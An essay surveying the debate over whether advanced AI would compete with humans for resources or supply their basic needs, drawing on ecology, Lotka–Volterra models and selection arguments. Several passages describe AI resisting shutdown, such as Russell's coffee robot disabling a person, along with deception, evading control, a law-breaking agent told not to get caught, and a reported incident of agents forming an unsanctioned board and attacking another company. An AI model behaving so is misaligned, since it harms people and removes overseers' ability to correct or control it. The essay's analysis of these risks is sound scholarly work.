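# Would advanced AI compete with humans or cooperate as a provider of basic needs?

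## The question and its origins

Highly capable machines could provide for people's basic needs or compete with people for the resources that meet them. They might grow and deliver food, run power stations, build and heat houses, and nurse the sick so cheaply that nobody goes without. They might also occupy farmland, burn fuel and draw water that people need, until people can no longer get enough to live on. Today the debate is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), computer programs that do work which once took human thought, and the robots, factories and power plants that such programs might run. The debate began in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and has borrowed from biology ever since.

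### Terms

Ecologists, the biologists who study how living things affect one another, sort relationships by what each party gains or loses.

| Relationship | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | Two parties need the same limited resource, so that more for one leaves less for the other | Weeds and lettuces in one bed draw on the same water and light |
| Cooperation (between species, mutualism) | Each party's conduct benefits the other | A bee takes nectar from a flower and carries its pollen |
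| Parasitism | One party gains by living on the other and harming it | A tick feeds on a dog's blood |
| Commensalism | One party gains and the other is unaffected | A bird nests in a tree, which neither gains nor suffers |

None of these words implies an intention. It also matters who the two parties are. Two bakeries compete with each other for customers, who usually gain from it.

Basic needs are what a person must have to live: food, water, energy (such as for heating in winter), shelter and health care. A provider is a person, institution or machine that supplies others' basic needs, as a town's waterworks does.

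A single machine can cooperate with people in one respect and compete with them in another. For example, a town's power station might produce 100 megawatts, of which homes and shops use 60 and a data centre uses 30 to steer the harvest machinery and read the hospital's X-rays. The data centre gets electricity and upkeep, the townspeople get food and diagnoses, and there is power to spare. If the data centre grows until it needs 50 megawatts, total demand rises to 110, and every extra megawatt it receives leaves one fewer for the homes and shops. The data centre still helps with the harvest and reads X-rays as well as before, but it now competes with the townspeople for electricity. This can happen without anyone's intentions changing.

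Much of the debate also depends on natural selection, in which a population changes because variants that survive or copy themselves better become more common. Natural selection requires three conditions: members of the population differ (variation), offspring tend to share their parents' differences (inheritance), and those differences affect how many offspring each member leaves (differential reproduction). Suppose some dandelions in a lawn grow taller than others, and the seedlings of short plants tend to be short. If the mower cuts the tall ones before they seed, the lawn will hold mostly short dandelions after enough summers, even though neither the dandelions nor the gardener intended that result. The three conditions don't require cells or genes, so programs could also meet them if they differed, their copies kept the differences, and those differences affected how many copies each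 program left.

### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler, an English writer, obtained Darwin's book shortly after arriving in New Zealand, where he farmed sheep. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, he published an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in late 1862. On 13 June 1863, The Press of Christchurch published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. Butler writes in a mock-solemn tone, calling a watch a "little animal" descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, but he makes an argument that includes both machines competing with humans and machines providing for their basic needs.

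Butler claims that machines evolve, with "subservience to the use of man" doing for them what natural selection does for animals and plants. This favors machines that are useful to people, but people also find it useful to give machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves. Butler expects self-regulation to become for machines what intellect has been for humans, and he concludes that, in the course of ages, humans will be the inferior race.

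Butler then predicts that humans will stand to machines as horses and dogs now stand to humans, and will probably live better in that state than in their present "wild" one. He argues that machines need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones, so they have as much cause to treat people well as people have to look after their livestock. To support this, he imagines that every animal in Great Britain except man died and all trade with other countries stopped. The loss of human life would be fearful, and he thinks machines would be as badly off without people, or worse.

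In Butler's account, people are the providers. They feed and doctor the machines and are treated kindly in return. The kindness lasts only as long as the machines need this service, so Butler's case for it depends on his claim that the production of new machines will "remain always in our hands". He contradicts that claim a few sentences later, when he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, because human interest lies in that direction and machines already help to make machines.

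Butler's Press letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that if people say this is impossible, they prove that their servitude has already begun. In the letter, people lose their supremacy, and a growing number spend their working lives tending machines. Butler does not predict that machines will starve people or take their land.

In a preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler recalls that he rewrote and enlarged the letter for another paper in 1865. He adds that a second article, which took a different view of machines, became the basis of several pages of the novel. The people of Erewhon have destroyed their advanced machinery after one of their scholars warned that it would supplant them. Another scholar answers that a machine is only a limb that people carry outside the body. On this view, a man cannot compete with his spade any more than he can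 with his own arm. But the argument loses its force once a machine can act and maintain itself without an owner.

### Moravec's robot industries

By the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines that would need no human labour. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he forecast robots with general human competence by about 2040 and asked how people would live once robots ran the industries that produce food and manufactured goods.

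Moravec describes how people could lose access to essential goods even if no robot were hostile. They would earn their living by serving and amusing one another, and would spend some of that income on food and goods from the robot industries. The money would stay there, because robots would not buy human services. Production costs and prices would plummet, but human incomes would shrink too. In what he calls the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody had the money to buy.

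Moravec proposes returning the money to the public. Shareholders would keep receiving dividends, but he doubts a voting majority would tolerate being dominated by a few hereditary owners. James Albus, an automation specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec prefers to tax the robot companies and pay the proceeds out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he calls this retiring "the entire human race". Voters' main job would then be to make sure the robot industries kept supporting them. They could fine or dissolve a company that misbehaved, buy force from other companies to use against it, or build obedience into its governing software.

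Moravec made a bleaker forecast a few years later in his book *Robot*. It owes much of its fame to Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, quotes the central passage. The argument runs as follows:

1. Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern placental mammals displaced almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years.
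2. In a completely free market, superior robots would affect humans as those placentals affected the marsupials.
3. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would drive the price of these beyond human reach.
4. Humans could then no longer afford the necessities of life, and would be "squeezed out of existence".

A single exchange of animals between two continents is weak support for "almost never" in the opening premise, and many native species survive alongside newcomers. The third premise matters more to the argument and does not depend on the marsupial example. It holds that robots would compete with each other and harm people only incidentally. The conclusion also assumes a completely free market, and Moravec immediately adds that people do not live in one. Governments could use taxes to support human populations "in high style" on the fruits of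 robot labour, perhaps for a long while.

The two forecasts differ on prices. In the 1993 essay, necessities are nearly free and people lack income, because the robots consume so little. In *Robot*, the industries need matter, energy and space for their own operations, so necessities become expensive. A modest pension is enough to buy food in the first case, but in the second it has to rise as machines bid up the price of the land on which food is grown.

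Joy also reports Moravec's view that the main human job of the century will be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries". It is doubtful that this is cooperation in the sense of mutual benefit. The industries pay taxes, which fund pensions, which pensioners spend on the industries' products. The industries end up with the same money and fewer goods. A single company still gains by winning customers from its rivals, but the industries as a whole mainly gain permission to keep operating.

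Moravec did not expect the arrangement to be permanent. In his synopsis of the book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he compares "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to support them "for a while", to grown children who care for elderly parents. He thinks the future belongs to the "wild" ones, which are beyond human constraints. In the 1993 essay, these develop in space, where companies cut off from Earth rewrite themselves without direction from human voters and their built-in laws become less important. An entity that falls behind its neighbours there is likely to be eaten for its materials and energy, and Moravec expects parasites to evolve in both hardware and software. So he expects cooperation on Earth, where law and taxes maintain it, and open competition in space, where they do not reach. This did not alarm him much, because he regarded the machines as humanity's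 descendants.

### Joy's warning

Joy was alarmed, and he had come to the subject through a different text, a passage by Theodore Kaczynski that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had reprinted. Kaczynski was the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy calls the crimes murderous but felt compelled to answer the reasoning. Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people can. People then hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until they depend on the machines so completely that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Butler had expected machines to treat people well because the machines needed them, but in Kaczynski's version people depend on machines that need nothing from them.

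Kaczynski also considers a case where a small elite keeps control of the machines. If its members are kind, they make sure everyone's physical needs are met, and the rest of humanity lives like domestic animals. Butler had earlier described much the same condition, half-jokingly, as an improvement.

Joy's essay is also an early example of writing that discusses pests and pathogens alongside intelligent machines. He mentions bacteria resistant to antibiotics, mosquitoes resistant to the insecticide DDT, and malaria parasites resistant to several drugs. Resistance is a heritable ability to survive a treatment meant to kill. Joy offers these organisms as examples of unintended consequences, in which people intervened in a complex system and it changed in ways they had not predicted. He does not claim that robots will evolve as mosquitoes did, though the discussion of Moravec's marsupials a few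 paragraphs later could suggest that reading.

Joy comes close to an evolutionary argument elsewhere. He argues that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines differ from earlier dangerous technologies because they can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, while "one bot can become many". He thinks it is a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that can make evolved copies of itself. Such a species would have the reproduction, variation and inheritance that selection requires, but Joy does not ask which traits selection would favour.

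Joy's clearest example of competition is artificial "plants" that have no intelligence or aims. He quotes Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), as warning that such plants, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, could out-compete real ones and crowd the biosphere with inedible foliage. People would starve, though the plants would have no knowledge of them. To prevent this and similar dangers, Joy proposes that we stop developing the most dangerous technologies, on the model of the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

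### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether something needs a mind to compete. Drexler's plants suggest it does not, whereas Butler's machines gain supremacy through something like intellect. If mindless things can compete for what people need, then evidence that AI systems lack consciousness or ambition would settle little about the danger.

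Mindless competition is possible, but that alone does not make AI likely or unlikely to compete with people. Whether it would compete depends on what the systems need, how scarce those things are, and who or what determines which systems multiply. Butler's selection by usefulness would favour very different machines from selection on Moravec's space frontier.

The remaining question is whether machines would keep supplying people once they had started. A provider can fail without competing with its customers, as a waterworks does when it goes bankrupt. A provider that does compete with them, like the data centre in the imagined town, can still supply them for years, as long as law, payment or its own dependence on people gives it reason to.

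## Whether competition needs a mind

Many people argue about whether machines have minds because they assume a machine would need one to compete with them. "Mind" is a loose word, and the debate mixes up four properties that can occur separately. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Intelligence is the ability to work out how to reach a goal. Having a goal means choosing actions for their effect on some outcome. The fourth property, being copied, is not mental, but people easily confuse it with the others because humans, the most familiar intelligent beings, have all four.

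### Four properties and four cases

| | Conscious? | Intelligent? | Has goals? | Copied? | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plant shading its neighbour | Probably not | No | No | Yes, through seeds | Light, water |
| The rabies virus | No | No | No | Yes, by its host's cells | The host's body |
| A computer worm | No | No | Only its author's | Yes, by itself | Processor time, network capacity |
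| A chess engine | Probably not | At chess | To win the game | By people who install it | Processor time, electricity |

Something can compete for a resource without wanting it. A tall weed stunts the lettuce beneath it by blocking the light, and solar panels would shade a wheat field just as thoroughly if a faulty purchasing program kept ordering them. The writer Michael Chorost has argued, however, that a machine would have to be conscious to threaten humanity. In a Slate passage that SelfAwarePatterns' *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016) quotes with approval, he reasons that the AI would have to want something, such as to cover the Earth in solar panels, and that an entity must be able to feel in order to value anything. When people resisted, it would also have to imagine countermeasures and want to carry them out. His point about countermeasures is stronger, because defeating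 people's efforts to stop something does seem to require planning, although bacteria survive antibiotics without imagining anything.

Rabies is the usual example of harm without intelligence. The virus spreads in saliva, and infected dogs often become aggressive and bite other animals, which passes it on. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* uses this case to argue that an organism can manipulate another without being cleverer than it. The Hungarian centre was announcing a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. "Manipulate" here describes only the effect on the dog. Variants that happened to make dogs more likely to bite left more copies. Rabies is good evidence that harm needs no intelligence, but the virus is a parasite rather than a competitor, so the shading plants are better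 evidence about competition.

Intelligence may still make a large difference, even well below the human level. *Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of letting robots evolve, argues that physical robots as intelligent as animals could do significant harm, particularly if many worked together as ants and wasps do.

A program can compete for resources without having goals or intelligence. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another across a network. Its author presumably had a goal, but the worm only carries out instructions, and it still takes processor time that other programs need. Having goals and intelligence at chess also doesn't make a program a more serious competitor for anything outside the game. A chess engine chooses moves for their effect on the game and can beat any human player, but that skill doesn't get it more electricity. It might slow down other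 programs on the same computer, but an engine that played badly and ran for just as long would slow them equally.

Competition does not require copying either. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human help and keep getting better at it. That may be right about evolution, but the data centre in the imagined town came to compete with the homes for electricity without ever copying itself. People could also go on building machines until the machines' needs crowded out human needs. Copying matters because it lets demand grow without anyone deciding to increase it.

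Copying also does not guarantee evolution. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) states that computer viruses and worms replicate themselves but cannot evolve. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) describes a search of three billion random sequences in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves inside a computer. The search found 170 sequences that could copy themselves, and the paper concludes from these that a random replicator is likely to be able to evolve, but not guaranteed to be. A worm could therefore spread across a network and take up much of its capacity without ever becoming better at spreading.

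### Using up a resource and blocking access to it

Competition does require a scarce resource that both parties need. Ecologists distinguish two ways in which one party can deprive the other of it.

In exploitative competition, one party uses up the resource. Lecture notes from West Virginia University give the example of two Antarctic plants that draw water or nutrients from the same patch of soil and shade each other. The parties need not meet. Stevens's *Competition* explains that grasses competing for nitrogen harm one another by making it scarce.

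In interference competition, one party blocks the other's access. *Competition*, a draft textbook chapter (Stratton, 2010), gives the example of male bighorn sheep fighting over mates. A data centre would compete exploitatively if it drained a town's reservoir to cool its processors. It would interfere if its software closed the valve on the town's pipe while the reservoir was still full. Interference needs no mind either, though it looks more deliberate. Some computer worms encrypt the files on every machine they reach, so that the owners cannot open them.

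Whether a resource is scarce can be hard to judge from outside. Stratton recounts a well-known argument by the ecologists Hairston, Smith and Slobodkin that plant-eating animals rarely run short of food, because the world generally looks green, so something else, such as predators or the weather, must keep their numbers down. Gary Belovsky and his colleagues tested this on two species of grasshopper in Montana. They put extra young grasshoppers into net cages on the prairie, and whatever the starting number, the adults settled at about ten per square metre, close to the natural density. More grasshoppers survived in cages that the researchers watered to grow more grass, so food was limiting their numbers.

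Machines and people both need electricity, but they would not be competing for it if a shortage of computer chips or a legal cap kept the number of machines low enough to leave electricity to spare.

### The Lotka–Volterra equations

The standard mathematical model of competition is named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it in the 1920s. Suppose lettuces and weeds seed themselves in one garden bed. The equations give the rate at which each population grows or shrinks:

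dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

The symbols mean the following:

- N₁ is the number of lettuces and N₂ the number of weeds.
- dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change over time, t.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per plant when there is plenty of room.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, meaning how many lettuces the bed would support without weeds and how many weeds it would support without lettuces.
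- α (alpha) is the effect of one weed on the lettuces, measured in lettuces. If α is 0.5, two extra weeds slow the lettuces' growth as much as one extra lettuce would.
- β (beta) is the effect of one lettuce on the weeds, measured in weeds.

The expression in brackets is the room left for that kind of plant. The plant's population grows when the expression is positive, shrinks when it is negative and stays the same when it is zero.

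Suppose both carrying capacities are 100, and α and β are both 0.5. The populations stop changing when N₁ = 100 − 0.5N₂ and N₂ = 100 − 0.5N₁. Substituting the second into the first gives N₁ = 50 + 0.25N₁, so N₁ = 50 / 0.75, or about 67 lettuces, and the same calculation gives about 67 weeds. Each population is a third smaller than it would be alone, but both persist. The general formula for the lettuces is N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂) / (1 − αβ), which applies whenever the two can live together.

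Now suppose the weeds grow taller, so that α rises to 1.5 while β stays at 0.5. With 50 of each in the bed, the room left for lettuces is 100 − 50 − 75 = −25, so they decline. The room left for weeds is 100 − 50 − 25 = 25, so they spread. As the weeds approach 100, even a few surviving lettuces face a shortfall of about 50, so they keep declining until none are left. The weeds settle at 100 without ever attacking the lettuces.

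The two species can coexist only if each can increase from low numbers while the other is at its carrying capacity. LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* stresses this condition because many textbooks misstate it. Stratton writes it as α < K₁/K₂ < 1/β. The taller weeds don't meet it, because α is 1.5 and K₁/K₂ is only 1. If the two plants use almost the same resources, with α and β both at 0.9, they can coexist only if K₁/K₂ is between 0.9 and 1.11. Lecture slides from UNBC, a Canadian university, list four outcomes: the species coexist, the first excludes the second, the second excludes the first, or neither can invade once the other is established.

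The equations have no term for consciousness, intelligence or goals. The condition for coexistence doesn't include the growth rates either. In the model, machines that multiplied faster would reach their final number sooner, but whether people could recover from low numbers alongside them would depend on the capacities and on the effects α and β.

The equations cannot show that people and machines will compete, because overlapping needs are an assumption of the model. Someone has to measure α and β. These and the carrying capacities are also constants in the model, as noted in the UNBC slides. For machines, these values would probably change, since a more efficient processor needs less power and a new power station adds to the supply.

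Belovsky's two grasshopper species have needs that overlap only in part. The migratory grasshopper eats both grasses and broad-leaved plants, whereas its competitor, the white-whiskered grasshopper, won't eat broad-leaved plants even when it is running out of grass. Broad-leaved plants kept the migratory grasshoppers alive, so their number in the cages never fell below about three, however many competitors the researchers added.

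Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* suggests that humans might keep a niche because they need things machines do not, such as oxygen and organic food. This is weaker protection than the grasshoppers had. Machines do not eat wheat, but wheat needs land, sunlight and fresh water, and machines could use all three. The difference in needs protects people only if machines also leave them the resources to produce food, which depends on how much energy and land each actually needs.

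The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further and claims that an efficiently self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert resources vital to human survival, because people and AI systems share resources. The equations do not support such a general claim, because weak competitors can coexist indefinitely and something other than the shared resource may limit the machines first. But coexistence in this model is not very reassuring. A stable outcome can mean 67 lettuces instead of 100, which in a human population would be a third fewer people.

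### Instrumental convergence

Machines that never copied themselves could also come into conflict with people through planning. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek survival and resources as means to those goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described such tendencies in 2008 as "basic AI drives", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea. The argument runs as follows:

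1. A capable machine has some goal and plans how to reach it.
2. For most goals, the machine is more likely to succeed if it keeps running and has more energy, money and computing power.
3. Such a machine will therefore tend to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, unless something in its goal or its surroundings counteracts this.
4. People need many of the same resources, so the machine will compete with them.

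The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that has to solve a hard mathematical problem and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the task. The machine is not hostile to anyone, and it need not be conscious.

The argument requires a machine with a goal and enough intelligence to plan, both of which the weeds lack. The machine does not need to copy itself, since one would be enough. The second premise is the weakest, because extra resources help with some goals more than others. Almost unlimited computing power might help solve an open-ended research problem, but it does not help water one garden.

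### The objection that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun reject the fear of a machine takeover in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in 2019. Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
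2. In animals, natural selection produced intelligence and the survival instinct together, because both helped their bearers to survive and reproduce.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. Their intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people set, and they have no reason of their own to seek dominance.

Zador and LeCun support the first step with examples from other animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Male elephants fight for dominance, but they link this to mating and testosterone rather than intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar point earlier, saying that stories of murderous machines project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reproduces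 the passage.

The first step seems right, and the chess engine is a good example. But the conclusion does not follow if a machine can have reasons to seek power without an instinct for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this reply in an online exchange with LeCun that Parlons Futur reposted. He described a simple decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person first. The best solution includes pressing the button. Russell emphasised that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct, and he called this a simple mathematical observation.

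LeCun answered that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that a competent designer would build safeguards into its objective. This limits Russell's argument without refuting it, because his example still shows that a machine can have a reason to disable people. It does not show how many of the machines people build would have such a reason or act on it. TurnTrout makes a similar criticism of both sides in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, arguing that they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for a machine, or that a machine learns to seek power in training.

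People might also supply the ambition that machines lack. The Scientific American article on humanity's evolutionary past accepts that AI may have no intrinsic desire to dominate, but notes that humans certainly do. It describes hypothetical companies that humans own and machines run, where the owners use the machines' capability to pursue their own desire to dominate. Zador and LeCun's third step also holds only as long as AI systems stay outside natural selection, and researchers such as Dan Hendrycks doubt that they will.

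The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a more developed version of the objection in *What Does AI Want?*. He argues that the word "goal" has two meanings. The goals of evolved creatures are drives that persist across situations and belong to a self that tries to preserve itself. Digital systems have goals only in the sense of narrow, context-dependent targets, which involve no self. He thinks most stories of AI takeover begin with goals like a program's and slip into treating them like an animal's.

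Boudry treats deception the same way. A moth whose wing markings fool predators doesn't know it is deceiving them, but the deception helps its genes spread. He argues that once a company has deployed a language model, the model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone, so what looks like deception is an imitation of deceptive people. He also quotes the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, who expects even a superintelligent machine to wait for input.

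Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that deception, whether it evolved or emerged from training, gives a machine leverage over people, especially if the machine can also act on its own. That leverage could help it gain further abilities, such as copying itself with heritable differences. This is a good reply about immediate harm, because misleading a power-station operator has the same effect whether or not the machine has anything to gain. Boudry's distinction still matters for predicting longer-term behaviour, because a system without lasting drives might mislead someone during one task and never try again, whereas an animal with a stake in the outcome would keep trying.

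Readers responded to Boudry's essay by citing an incident from July 2026. During a computer-security test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents set up an unsanctioned message board, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an independent investigation, said the agents worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because they thought it might be generally useful to them as a group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, which fits badly with Kaplan's picture of a machine that sits and waits. But the agents were working on a task people had given them, so the incident is not evidence that they had lasting drives.

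Boudry accepts that things without desires can be dangerous. As he puts it, a virus may not "want" to kill anyone but can still wreak havoc. He also accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually produce machines with drives of their own, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. So he and his critics agree that mindless competition is possible, but they disagree about whether today's AI systems have goals in the sense that matters and how close those systems are to evolving without human control.

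### What intelligence and consciousness change

Intelligence can make a competitor much more effective. An intelligent machine could take a larger share of a resource, which in the Lotka–Volterra model would raise its effect on people. It could also find uses for things that only people had needed before, leaving people with fewer resources they don't have to share. Unlike a weed, it could foresee that people would cut its power and take control of the switch first. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that selecting AI systems for intelligence will make them better at deceiving people and escaping control, although chess engines have become far stronger without becoming harder to control.

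Intelligence can also reduce competition. Unlike plants competing for water, two intelligent parties can negotiate, keep accounts and invest in a larger supply. Zador and LeCun suggest that people would think of intelligence mainly as an aid to cooperation if they had evolved from a less quarrelsome animal. Planning can serve competition or cooperation, so a machine's intelligence alone does not determine which it will pursue.

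A data centre that uses 50 megawatts leaves the same amount of electricity for a nearby town whether or not the AI running in it feels anything. Consciousness is still morally important. If the AI can suffer, people may wrong it by switching it off, and its claim to electricity may deserve some weight against theirs. If it feels nothing, it has no welfare to weigh against the harm people suffer when it takes what they need.

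The appearance of consciousness could affect competition by changing how people behave. *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse* argues that humans evolved to treat anything that seems conscious as if it were. This worked while intelligence and consciousness went together, but AI may soon have more general intelligence than any human but less self-aware consciousness than a dog. People who believe a machine is suffering may refuse to cut its power during a shortage, and it would then keep its share of the electricity even if it felt nothing.

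## Whether selection would make AI systems selfish

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the case that natural selection will shape AI systems, contrary to what Zador and LeCun assume. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems vary, people copy some of them more than others, and the copies keep many of the original's traits. AI populations therefore meet the conditions for natural selection.
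2. Companies and armed forces compete, and those that hold back lose ground. Competition therefore decides which systems spread, whatever their designers intended.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, such as deceiving people, seeking power and resisting shutdown.
4. The mechanisms that produce altruism in nature would not lead AI systems to treat humans well.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

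A selfish trait helps its bearer spread at others' expense, as a weed's height does when it shades out lettuces. The term doesn't describe motives. Hendrycks also makes the stronger claim that AI systems with selfish traits would have no motivation to cooperate with people.

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with two companies, one that tells its AI agent never to break the law and a less careful one that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. It will probably earn more, so other companies will copy it, even if none of them intended to build an agent that breaks the law. Hendrycks calls the story speculative, but he is firmer in a set of lecture slides (Hendrycks, 2024): "Some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection." Misalignment is a mismatch between what an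 AI system does and what people want from it.

### Whether AI systems evolve

The premise about variation and copying is hard to deny. Developers train many models, users abandon the ones that disappoint them, and new models keep much of what worked in the old ones. Hendrycks takes his conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who set them out in 1970. He adds that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. A human generation takes decades, while several generations of AI might pass within minutes.

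In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but never mutate, and empires grow at different rates without having offspring, so both resemble natural selection only in some respects. To compare such cases, Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", in which each dimension is one way a population can be more or less like the textbook case.

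| Dimension | A textbook case, such as wild rabbits | AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Designers' deliberate changes, perhaps copying errors too |
| Size of the steps | Mostly small | Often a wholesale redesign |
| Inheritance | From two parents | From earlier models and from rivals' ideas |
| Foresight | None | Engineers partly predict what a change will do |

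Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight. They argue that the more control intelligent designers have over a process, the less it resembles blind selection, and the less reason there is to expect the traits that blind selection tends to produce. Companies also borrow freely from one another, which mixes the lines of descent and leaves selection less to act on.

This is a fair objection to inferring an AI's character from the history of animals, but it doesn't show that AI would evolve slowly or harmlessly. Foresight makes evolution safer only if whoever has it wants a safe result. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research considers some of the same differences from biology dangerous, because AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design instead of relying on lucky mutations. The magazine Stuff gives the example of a language model that predicts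 which function it needs in order to replicate, then finds code for it and builds it in.

Selection also continues when AI systems are designed. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs that write their own successors. In this model, evolution favors programs that leave more descendants, whether or not they are useful to anyone. But if people could estimate a system's usefulness accurately and made copying depend on it, the same process could make AI more useful.

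### Whether competition overrides design

Hendrycks expects competition to gradually weaken human oversight. At first, people check everything an AI system produces. After months without finding anything to correct, they stop, because checking costs money. They then give the system vaguer tasks, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to do this fall behind their competitors.

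Boudry and Friederich reply that ruthless market competition differs from blind selection, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers avoid an aircraft model that keeps crashing, and it loses its licence to fly. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry also cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who argues that competition between AI companies has given them strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that models' scores on alignment tests have risen.

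The aviation example works because passengers can see a crash and are the ones who die in it. Other harms fall on people who aren't the customer. An AI agent that misleads the bank it works for will probably lose the contract, but one that misleads borrowers to the bank's profit may well win more contracts. So competition can select for or against safety, depending on who is harmed, whether anyone notices, and whether a regulator acts. Hendrycks's premise is plausible for hidden harms to outsiders and much weaker for failures that embarrass the buyer. Rising test scores don't settle whether competition favours safety, because they measure only the behaviour the tests cover.

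### What selection rewards

Selection favours selfishness only when the environment rewards it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, show this with a model in which an AI agent must choose between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy of the agent. Copies that chose the rewarded action leave a fixed number of new copies, and the others leave none.

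Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if every copy does so, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct. Its chance of lasting ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

Now let a share f of the copies choose the task, and let each successful copy leave k new ones. The population multiplies by kf when the environment rewards the task and by k(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Its average growth per generation, in logarithms, is

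g = log k + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8. The best mix therefore matches how often the environment rewards each action. With k = 2, a population with this mix grows by about 21 per cent a generation in the long run, while one with an even split stays the same size. The population with the 80/20 mix lasts, even though each copy succeeds 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), less often than a copy that always does the task.

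In this model, the copies that ignore the rule go extinct. Hendrycks's law-breaking agent would also go extinct if regulators occasionally shut down every copy of an agent caught breaking the law, so it would prosper only where breaking the law reliably benefits it.

The model also supports some of Hendrycks's worry. If developers train agents in a sandbox (a closed test environment) that rewards only completed tasks, selection favours agents that always put the task first. Adding a second objective, to follow a rule, with a fixed weight doesn't fully solve this, because as long as the task has some positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

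Brennan and colleagues compare these agents with one that learns from experience how often people reward each action, which they call socialization. With enough experience, the agent learns the trade-offs that people reward, but later training can undo this. In a simplified example, an agent has seen people reward following a rule 100 times and acts on the running average. After ten rounds in a sandbox that rewards only the task, it breaks the rule about 9 per cent of the time (10/110), and after 100 rounds, half the time. Deeper socialization takes proportionally longer to reverse, and an agent that forgets old experience is easier to corrupt. A hard prohibition can't erode in this way, but it also can't adapt if the rule was a mistake.

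In the model, all the copies can go extinct at once only because of the artificial assumption that they face the same test at the same time and that failure is total. Brennan and colleagues tested the learning results only on small neural networks, and they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way. Still, the model shows that the claim "natural selection favours selfishness" is incomplete without an account of what the environment rewards.

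### Whether altruism would extend to people

Biologists have found several ways natural selection can produce behaviour that helps others. Hendrycks doubts that these would protect people from more capable AI systems.

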